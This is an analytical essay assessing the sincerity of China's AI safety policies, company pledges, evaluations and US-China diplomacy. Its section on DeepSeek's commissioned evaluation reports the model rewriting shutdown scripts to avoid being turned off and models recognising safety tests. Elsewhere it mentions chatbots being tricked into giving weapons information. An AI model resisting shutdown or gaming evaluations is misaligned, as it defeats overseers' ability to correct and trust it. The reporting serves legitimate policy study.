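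The framework also shows how much *anquan* can cover. Its list of risks includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips, and its opening principles call promoting AI innovation the "first priority". These passages on national strategy support Colville, but the framework also discusses loss of control, which suggests that the regulator shares Western fears. The text does not show which concern officials would act on first.

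### What would separate the readings

The CAC's continued censorship of models is weak evidence about whether China's leaders are concerned about frontier risk, because a government could want to control chatbots' political answers whether or not it had that concern.

A mandatory test for help with biological or chemical weapons would be much more informative, especially if it had a strict pass mark and regulators delayed a popular model that failed. The state might impose such a test to protect itself from terrorists, but the concern would still be real. A test for cyber misuse would be weaker evidence of a concern shared with the West, since Chinese officials already fear attacks on their own networks and might worry less about attacks on other countries. Mandatory tests of whether a model resists shutdown or deceives evaluators would be the clearest sign of concern about loss of control,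 because they have little use in censorship.

Which models the rules cover also matters. If officials care only about public opinion, they have no reason to test a biology model sold to a few laboratories or a coding model used only by a company's own engineers. Rules that applied to models because of their abilities, whether or not the public could use them, would be hard to explain as content control.

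A national AI law could make that change. In early 2026 scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed that developers of foundation models should monitor and assess the risk of catastrophes caused by loss of control, and take technical measures to prevent them. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. The statement does not commit the government to the scholars' proposal.

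The CAC does not publish what it tests, so regulators may already ask about weapons or loss of control in private. However, every industry insider Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 expected content to be the main focus. A new requirement for all public chatbots would be hard to keep secret for long, because the companies, their lawyers and any outside testers would have to know about it.

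## Company pledges and the safety association

China's regulators do not yet require tests for frontier risk, but many Chinese companies have promised to run them voluntarily. A company's pledge is easier to check than a speech about human survival because it lists specific actions, such as setting up a safety team. Analysts have judged CnAISDA similarly, by comparing its work with its founding aims.

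### What 17 companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They included the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and larger companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with CAICT, launched the pledge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists six promises:

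- to give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- to test models rigorously, for example by red-teaming;
- to strengthen data security;
- to make AI software and hardware more secure;
- to be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- to advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

The pledge closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. The Seoul signatories agreed to produce safety frameworks, in which a company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and states what it will do if a model crosses one. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen until the model's safeguards had withstood attacks by experts. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign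 in Seoul. 01.AI and MiniMax signed in February 2025, on the sidelines of the next summit in Paris.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments and found similar promises, sometimes in identical wording. Singer inferred that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones, and that a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards had emerged among leading developers in both countries.

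The first inference is hard to doubt, since two groups of drafters would rarely arrive at identical wording by chance. The second is weaker, because shared wording is mostly evidence of what the drafters in Beijing had read, and 17 companies might sign a text from a ministry's think tank whatever they thought of it. Colville's objection that the pledge is mainly about political security doesn't explain the promise of frontier safety research on agents and robots, which would be of little use for censorship.

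The two texts also differ on red lines, the point that matters most for sincerity. Singer noted that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what companies will do when a model reaches them, while the Chinese pledge has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. A company that sets such a threshold has agreed to act on the dangers it finds, perhaps by delaying a product, which goes further than promising to look for them through red-teaming. Singer suggested that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that its earlier crackdown on technology companies was over, which would mean the drafters left out the part most likely to conflict with growth.

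Singer also thought the pledge might foreshadow regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an industry pledge, which became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules began to appear in 2021 and 2022. If binding rules on frontier risk took as long, they would appear by about the end of 2027, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong. But the prediction rests on a single precedent, and regulators then already wanted to control online content.

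### Whether the companies followed through

CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It pointed them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, though it acknowledged that the pledge had no binding enforcement. The request sets the pledge apart from the Bletchley Declaration, because someone was asking the signatories what they had done. Outsiders would learn much more if CAICT published each company's answers.

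In July 2025 companies renewed the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under CnAISDA. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. Elmgren, Singer and Guest noted in AI Frontiers that several important companies were missing, most conspicuously DeepSeek. Six months earlier its R1 model had made it the best-known AI company in China, and its founder had met Xi. DeepSeek's absence weakened the claim that Chinese industry was united. The reason for it is less clear, since DeepSeek may have objected to the new text or simply not bothered to sign again.

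The same article found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. That is a fair criticism of Zhipu, which had had more than a year to produce a framework, but a harsher one of 01.AI and MiniMax, which had signed only that February. Other companies produced frameworks in similar time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. That is still fewer than the 16 companies that signed in Seoul, so Chinese companies were not alone in falling short.

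The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies from several countries on the same scale. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, reviewers credited Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Elon Musk's xAI with disclosing more about how they assess risk. They also complained that companies across the industry tested for too few risks and that outside reviews were far from independent. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed at the top. The Chinese developers do lag behind the best American ones, but so do some Western companies.

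A larger count came out in October 2026. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
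|---|---|---|
| Safety results matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such results available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The headline figure may make the companies look worse than they are. A developer that released its best model in ten sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score 10%, even though it had tested the model most likely to be dangerous. The count also begins more than three years before the December 2024 pledge. It covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show whether they disclose less than American ones. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them.

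The timing of the results is harder to excuse, because 22 of the 31 releases with published results had none available at launch. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately. The developer cannot recall those copies if a later test goes badly.

The body that follows up on the pledge is also careful not to embarrass the companies. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeffrey Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks and judged CAICT's clearly the best for regular updates, partly because the AIIA brings in companies to take part. But in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he noted that CAICT had anonymised most of its results, although its tests had identified high risks in Chinese models. CAICT may need to promise anonymity to get companies to cooperate, but this prevents outsiders from telling which signatories are neglecting the testing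 they promised.

By autumn 2026 several developers were taking steps like those in the pledge. Concordia AI's newsletter reported a new safety department at ByteDance, measures to curb the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks, and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The staged release is the most interesting because a developer that limits early access loses some users to competitors. But a developer can also stage a release for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

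### Red lines at the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The companies' pledge lacked thresholds, but the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets two for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A model that crosses the red line poses an intolerable risk and should not be developed or deployed any further.

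The two organisations then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that runs without human control;
- deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

Some models had crossed yellow lines, but none had crossed a red one. Several of the areas tested concern loss of control, and none requires a model to give politically acceptable answers. In AI Frontiers, Elmgren, Singer and Guest called the work a significant step forward, because Chinese evaluators had previously done little on strategic deception or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thought the risks the laboratory tested for and the methods it used were converging with those of American and British testers. The laboratory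 had used software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

These tests are better evidence of convergence than the pledge, since running them takes skilled staff and computing time. But they are evidence about only one laboratory, which is not among the nine leading developers in SemiAnalysis's count and whose framework does not bind those developers. The laboratory also has not faced the hard case of having to stop work on a model, because no model reached a red line.

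### How well the safeguards hold

Testing the models is a more direct way to check whether companies are reducing the risks they promised to address. In late 2025 researchers at the China Media Project easily got chatbots from DeepSeek and Alibaba to provide dangerous information about drugs and weapons. OpenAI had fixed the same weakness long before. The project also noted that, according to DeepSeek's own technical papers, people could trick its model into misbehaving up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said it had solved the problem with a separate "risk control system", but the researchers had got their results on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running.

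Colville asked why a country so fixated on AI regulation was behind on such a basic matter, and answered that safety comes second to national strategy. Lack of skill is not a convincing excuse, since the same companies had already trained their models to refuse many political questions. However, making a model withstand deliberate tricks is harder than making it refuse plain questions, and the draft of China's chatbot standard required only that models refuse plain questions. The companies had apparently put most of their effort into what regulators would check, which fits the impression of Asia Society's visitors that Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance.

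Concordia's risk monitoring platform follows models over time, unlike an informal test by a few researchers, which captures one moment. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents the platform's first results, which cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia calculated a risk index for each area. Over the year, the highest level any model had reached rose by 17% for chemical risks, 50% for loss of control and amounts in between for the other two areas. The indices for the GPT and Claude models stayed low. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in some areas, including cyberattacks.

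The later results were less encouraging. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Such an index can rise because models become more capable or because developers neglect safeguards, so the increase does not by itself show bad faith. But as models become more capable, a company must keep improving its safeguards just to hold the risk steady.

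The strongest evidence of follow-through by a Chinese company came from DeepSeek, which had skipped the 2025 renewal. DeepSeek commissioned an evaluation from Concordia AI, which published it in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on payment in advance. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without guardrails (extra protections around the model).

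Some of the findings were flattering. The model was much safer than its predecessor, and its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area. It could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Other findings were not what a company would choose to advertise:

- Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being turned off. With guardrails it did so in 12%.
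- When attackers adapted their methods to get around its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.
- Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 of those points, depending on the type of risk.

The guardrails only help people who use the model through a protected service. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the guardrails, which limits what the company's safety work can achieve. Concordia drew the same distinction, warning that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy.

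Concordia also warned that the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests. The true rate of resistance might be higher than measured if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or lower if it resisted because it treated the shutdown as part of a fictional story. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

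DeepSeek paid for an outside test and gave up control over the results, which a company indifferent to safety could easily have avoided. The evaluation is therefore some evidence of sincerity, though it demanded fairly little of the company. DeepSeek may also have wanted a report that European regulators would recognise. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Concordia mentions its selection for a European workshop on outside evaluators as one of its credentials. The timing also counts slightly against DeepSeek's sincerity, because the version number suggests that the model dates from 13 August, more than three months before the results appeared.

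Concordia also has an interest, because it presumably wants more such contracts. Even so, the arrangement was more independent than most of the outside reviews that the Future of Life Institute's experts had criticised a year earlier. DeepSeek's conduct also suggests that analysts should not read much into who signs a pledge. It signed in 2024 while its safeguards were weak, did not sign in 2025, and in 2026 went further towards the promised outside oversight than it had as a signatory.

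### How CnAISDA works

CnAISDA launched at a side event of the Paris summit. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and another think tank under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues studied the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

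The association's best-known figures include Andrew Yao, Xue, Yi Zeng and Zhou Bowen, who had all spoken publicly about AI safety before it was founded. Its main public advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua. The association's address and telephone number are also at Tsinghua.

Britain and the United States created new government bodies for AI safety, while China linked existing institutions, as Canada, France and India had done. The association's Chinese name includes the word for "network". Singer and colleagues attribute this structure to domestic rivalry. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's safety institute, and some set up websites that claimed the role. With a network, the government did not have to choose between them. The competition is weak evidence of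 sincerity, because the institutions probably would not have competed for the title unless they expected the leadership to value it.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues noted that CnAISDA lacked staff and a budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Several of CnAISDA's members already tested models with their own resources, but they would have had those resources without the association, so the resources are poor evidence of a new commitment.

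When the association launched in 2025, Fu wrote that it had government support, but Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. Later that year, AI Frontiers reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission had confirmed the government's backing. Lee associates that commission, China's economic planner, with speed, which may help explain why the association's name gives development as much prominence as safety. The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues thought this might be an attempt to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

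The association, CnAISDA, does most of its work abroad. Its website was available only in English, and it showed few signs of taking on domestic tasks such as testing Chinese models before release. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision to produce an institute that did such testing. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, though they thought the experts who built it were genuinely worried about catastrophic risk.

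The founding document supports this view of the experts. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and for advance warning of AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. By early 2025 such language was becoming less common. When France and India announced their own institutes that January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, and at the Paris summit the American vice president dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". A group that only wanted to be included in international discussions could have used milder language.

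### A kernel or mostly talk

In AI Frontiers, Elmgren, Singer and Guest described CnAISDA as "potentially a kernel of important things to come", then asked whether it was "mostly talk". The facts of 2025 fit both descriptions. A hopeful reader could say that the association gave worried scientists official backing and a reason to work together, and that this small coalition could later gain money and authority. A sceptic could reply that China gained a voice among foreign safety institutes while giving up almost nothing, and that its companies faced no new requirements.

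The three authors leaned towards caution. They wrote that the association had so far taken little substantive action and that frontier safety was a lower priority in China than AI development and economic growth. The indicators that would change their minds included whether Chinese developers complied with their commitments and whether CnAISDA took on a domestic role, which would be stronger evidence that the leadership cared about frontier risk. The most demanding indicator was whether CnAISDA could help China move from talking about these risks to reducing them.

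Singer and colleagues had already named the July 2025 conference in Shanghai as an early test of the association's influence. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Concordia AI reported that the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. Companies also renewed their pledge in the association's name. However, the renewal added little to the original, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a different organisation, WAICO, at the conference.

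By late 2026 two of the association's leaders, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai of CAICT, had taken leading roles in the new national standards group on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Singer and colleagues had predicted roughly this when they wrote that CnAISDA's real impact would probably come through its members. It is hard to know how much credit the association deserves, since Zhou already ran a major state laboratory and Wei worked for the industry ministry's think tank. Domestic testing has also grown largely outside the association. When DeepSeek wanted an independent evaluation of its model, it hired Concordia, which is not one of CnAISDA's founding members.

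## China's international proposals and the question of motive

CnAISDA is a small part of China's diplomacy on AI. Since 2023 Beijing has also proposed a set of principles, a plan to help poorer countries use AI, an action plan on governance and a new intergovernmental organisation. Sceptics point out that China would benefit from these proposals even if its leaders had no fear of AI. The proposals could raise China's standing, help its companies sell abroad and give its officials a say in rules that other countries might otherwise write without them.

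This is a good reason not to take the proposals at face value, as it was with the Bletchley signature, but a selfish motive is not evidence against a sincere one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders are worried about AI, and raises this to 40% when they propose joint safety testing. She then learns that the proposal would also help Huawei win contracts, and decides that China would have made it even if its leaders weren't worried. She should go back to 30%, but she has no reason to go lower, because a government that feared AI would want the contracts too.

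Sincere concern about safety and self-interest often occur together. An airline that wants to prevent crashes will also advertise its safety record. So it is more useful to ask which parts of a proposal self-interest can't explain, and whether any part would require China to give something up.

### The Action Plan and WAICO

The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It contains 13 proposals for international cooperation, on subjects that range from infrastructure to sustainability. Concordia AI picked out the safety provisions, and a self-interested explanation is available for most of them:

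| Safety provision | How it could help China in any case |
|---|---|
| Shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests | Exporters could use a Chinese test result in foreign markets |
| A global framework for sharing information about threats | Officials would learn about flaws in American models |
| Safety guidelines for open-source communities | Foreign users would have more confidence in Chinese open models |
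| More research on interpretability (how a model reaches its answers) and safety | Little direct benefit beyond more reliable products |

The research provision is the hardest to explain as salesmanship, but it is also among the easiest to agree to because the plan sets no budget. Concordia noted that the plan was published in the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

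The same conference included a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations. China's science minister named technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries as major challenges. Risk prevention was on the agenda, but the official summary did not stress it. Developing countries may have other priorities. When the United Nations collected more than 1,500 submissions for its own dialogue on AI governance, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building capacity. Offers of training and computing power are therefore a better way to win votes in the developing world than warnings about loss of control. Seeking those votes does not explain the safety provisions, which could reflect real concern or a wish to reassure Western governments and customers.

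WAICO fits the development side of this diplomacy. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, official media listed its aims as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. The founding countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. Brazil, Serbia, Kazakhstan and Cuba were reportedly among the members, but no major Western democracy joined. On 17 July Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

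Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the visitors who wrote for Asia Society, described two interpretations of the new body, WAICO. In the competitive interpretation, China created it to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN could agree on anything binding. UN members had held their first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva less than two weeks before the signing. In the complementary interpretation, WAICO would do much the same work as a fund that Guterres has proposed for skills, data and affordable computing, so the two could work together. Graylin thought the competitive interpretation was right about China's intent and the complementary one was right about what WAICO would do.

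Neither interpretation has much to do with frontier AI risk. When Graylin wrote in August 2026, WAICO had not yet produced a substantive work programme. Graylin advised watching for one, and for requests for observer status from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A programme of joint tests for dangerous abilities would be more relevant to China's sincerity about safety than training places, which are relevant mainly to its popularity.

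### Whether other countries should follow China's lead

In late 2025 *Nature* published an opinion article titled "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". According to Colville's summary for the China Media Project, the article argued that China's dedication to regulating AI made it well suited to lead international governance, and that other governments should support WAICO.

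Brian Tse of Concordia had made a related case in *TIME* that August, in "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." He was answering Americans who argue that the United States must race because China is indifferent to safety. Tse wrote that Chinese leaders regard safety as a condition for moving fast, and he cited Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who had told the Davos forum in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence.

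Ding's comparison of AI safety to a car's brakes shows how a government could sincerely want both safety and speed. But a government that wants safety so that it can develop AI faster has not offered to slow down, which limits what other countries can expect of it. The article in *Nature* has a different weakness, because heavy regulation of chatbot output is poor evidence of concern about frontier risk.

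Colville's reply to *Nature* began with what Chinese leaders had told their own officials. The government's 2017 AI plan named higher international status as the technology's main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever with a "lead goose effect", a reference to the bird that sets the course for the flock. In 2023 he launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for investing in foreign infrastructure. These texts establish that ambition came first, but the two earliest date from well before ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether Chinese leaders have since become concerned about safety as well.

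The expert interpretation released with the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is more damaging to the case for sincerity. Colville found that it described the framework as a way to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare for Chinese AI to expand globally. A Chinese expert explaining a Chinese policy had no obvious reason to invent a commercial motive. Yet official commentary on the same version also mentioned risks to human survival. The line about trust may also have been aimed at officials who care about exports and needed a reason to support safety work. The line is good evidence that the export motive exists, but not that it is the only one.

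An export motive can improve safety, though mainly where customers can see the result. A foreign buyer can easily find out whether a chatbot gives away recipes for explosives, but not whether a model would resist being shut down in some rare situation. A government that wanted only trust would therefore push companies to fix visible faults and would neglect hidden ones. In May 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One would expect this pattern from such a government, but also if loss of control were the harder problem, which it probably is.

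Colville also argued that local governments ignore safety when Beijing demands growth. They flouted environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s, and many people ignored basic safety protocols during the zero-Covid policy. Colville's recent example was Hello Auto, which a bicycle-sharing company set up in June 2025 with plans for 70,000 self-driving vehicles by 2027. Within months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan. A single start-up's accident is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a dangerous frontier model. The environmental example is better, but Colville also calls China an indispensable partner on the environment today, so a country can break its own rules for decades and still become a valuable partner.

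Colville's most testable claim was that China could no longer reverse course on open-source AI, whatever the risk of misuse, after Xi promised in November 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation with the world. That looks too strong. Asia Society's contributors cite July 2026 reports by Reuters and the *Financial Times* that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meeting with companies about restricting foreign access to the most capable ones. But laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models, and Kristy Loke, another contributor, saw little incentive for a blanket ban.

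If Beijing did impose such controls, it would lose some of the goodwill that open models have earned it. Officials might accept that loss to protect Chinese technology rather than to protect anyone from the models. The scope of the controls would help to distinguish these motives. A government concerned about safety would also restrict release at home, because a model that is too dangerous for foreigners to download is also too dangerous for Chinese criminals to have.

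### Rules that travel with products

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) develop the argument about exports in more detail in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Both are fellows of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Fedasiuk previously advised the State Department on China. They see three ways for Chinese rules to spread.

China can spread its AI rules abroad through the bodies that set technical standards. In 2025 Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies, many of them related to AI and the internet. China can also use regional agreements, such as the AI safety network that it and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in September 2025 to launch in 2026. Some analysts consider infrastructure the most important route. Chinese firms have invested or contracted more than $22 billion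 in digital projects across 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that runs its data centre on Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules because that is convenient.

Chinese products would already comply with such rules. An American company would have to build a separate model for each market, leave the market to Chinese competitors, or censor its product. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it censored its search results from 2006 and withdrew in 2010.

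The evidence is weakest on whether other countries are adopting China's rules. Wong and Fedasiuk mention joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese standards for ASEAN, but they name no foreign government that audits training data or registers algorithms as China does. They also acknowledge a debate about whether the number of Chinese proposals to standards bodies reflects skill or a wish to inflate the count.

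Their argument, though, does not depend on whether China is sincere. They write that Beijing would still gain diplomatically if its engagement were "more performative than substantive". A sincere Chinese safety standard could hurt American exporters just as much as a cynical one. They accept that the two governments share some aims, such as keeping AI out of the hands of bioterrorists and cybercriminals. They recommend that Washington join the same international bodies and promote American interests there. Following this advice would not show that American officials had stopped worrying about bioterrorism, and Chinese officials who promote their own country's interests should be judged by the same standard.

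Wong and Fedasiuk open with two recent events that they regard as part of a diplomatic offensive. On 5 May 2026 China's vice minister of science and technology promoted China's role in UN frameworks on AI. About a week earlier, two Chinese experts active in Beijing's governance work spoke by video to a panel on Capitol Hill and praised China's contributions to AI safety. The vice minister clearly spoke for the government. The panel is a weaker example, because Senator Bernie Sanders hosted it. One of the speakers was Xue, whose committee had already called for human control of AI in 2021, years before the panel. The government presumably did not object to the appearance, but that does not mean Beijing organised it.

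### The slowdown proposal

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI developers to slow down. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed it. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and he wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China.

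Amodei's essay also asked Washington for measures that Beijing was bound to dislike. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, lists a ban on selling China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible.

Beijing responded within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. The *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook aimed at China.

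Less than two weeks later, Xi told Trump in Washington that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). China's one-page statement on the summit gave few details.

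### Three readings of the refusal

On the harshest reading, the refusal showed that China's rhetoric was insincere. Its leaders had spoken of human control for years, but when someone proposed a way to keep it, they called the proposal fearmongering. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies had shaped. Su thinks Beijing regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty and will not jeopardise it after years of catching up. Colville's "China first" would predict this behaviour.

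Even a Chinese government that was frightened of AI would probably have refused. If American companies were ahead and both countries slowed down equally while the chip controls stayed in place, China would be agreeing to remain behind, which is what the plan's author wanted. The News International reported that some analysts already consider the chip controls a slowdown that Washington has forced on China alone. Two months earlier, Graylin found the same distrust in Shanghai, where people were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

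The refusal is therefore very weak evidence that the concern is not real. An analyst might think that an unconcerned government would refuse these terms 98% of the time and a concerned one 90% of the time. If she had put the probability that the concern was real at 30%, the refusal should lower it to 28%.

A government that thought the danger was close could have answered with its own terms, such as a joint slowdown in return for chips. Guo said only that all parties should work together. Distrust explains Beijing's refusal more easily than it explains the lack of a public counter-offer, although Beijing may have made one in private, and it agreed to talks soon afterwards.

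A third reading is that China worries about different risks. Kuo's scenario in The Straits Times, in which Beijing simply shuts down a rogue AI, fits this reading. Graylin also leaned this way, and thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in China, while proposals about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons might do better.

Other observers disagreed. Paul Triolo, who visited the same conference as Graylin, called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and heard a leading safety researcher joke that they could have written Xi's remarks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, and pointed out that the new version of China's safety framework, published the same month, covers AI that improves itself. These accounts are easier to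 reconcile given their different sources. Graylin's impressions came largely from companies and people close to the regulators, whereas Triolo and Wagner were discussing a speech and an official text. The different-risks reading probably fits most Chinese developers, but it does not fit the framework.

No government had offered China a mutual slowdown, though all three readings assume that China turned one down. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Unlike Xi, he was openly dismissive of the danger, and that week he called fears of human extinction a hoax. At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because Washington had also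 declined to slow down, China could not have accepted a mutual slowdown even if it had wanted to, so the episode cannot by itself show that China is insincere.

### What the November talks produced

Before the next meeting, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres.

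According to Bessent, the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as calling it very important. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but mentions no agreement about military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's account. On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

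The military agreement is weak evidence that Beijing is concerned about frontier models, even if Beijing keeps to it. Commanders on both sides already want to decide for themselves when their forces fight, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a person or a program had approved a strike. An exchange of testing methods would have been better evidence, but neither the Reuters report nor the Xinhua account mentions one.

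The incident channel may matter more in the long run. It resembles an arrangement that Graylin heard people discuss in Shanghai, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Washington and Moscow signed that agreement expecting to remain adversaries, so it did not depend on trust. Unofficial preparation for a similar AI arrangement goes back at least to July 2025, when Concordia, the Carnegie Endowment and several universities held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination.

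China gave up almost nothing by joining the channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China also stands to gain, since the most alarming models its officials have named are American and Beijing would like early warning of their failures. The real test of China's sincerity will come when a Chinese model causes an incident that Washington does not yet know about. Reporting it would embarrass a leading Chinese company and might bring new American sanctions, so a government that cared only about its image would be strongly tempted to conceal it.
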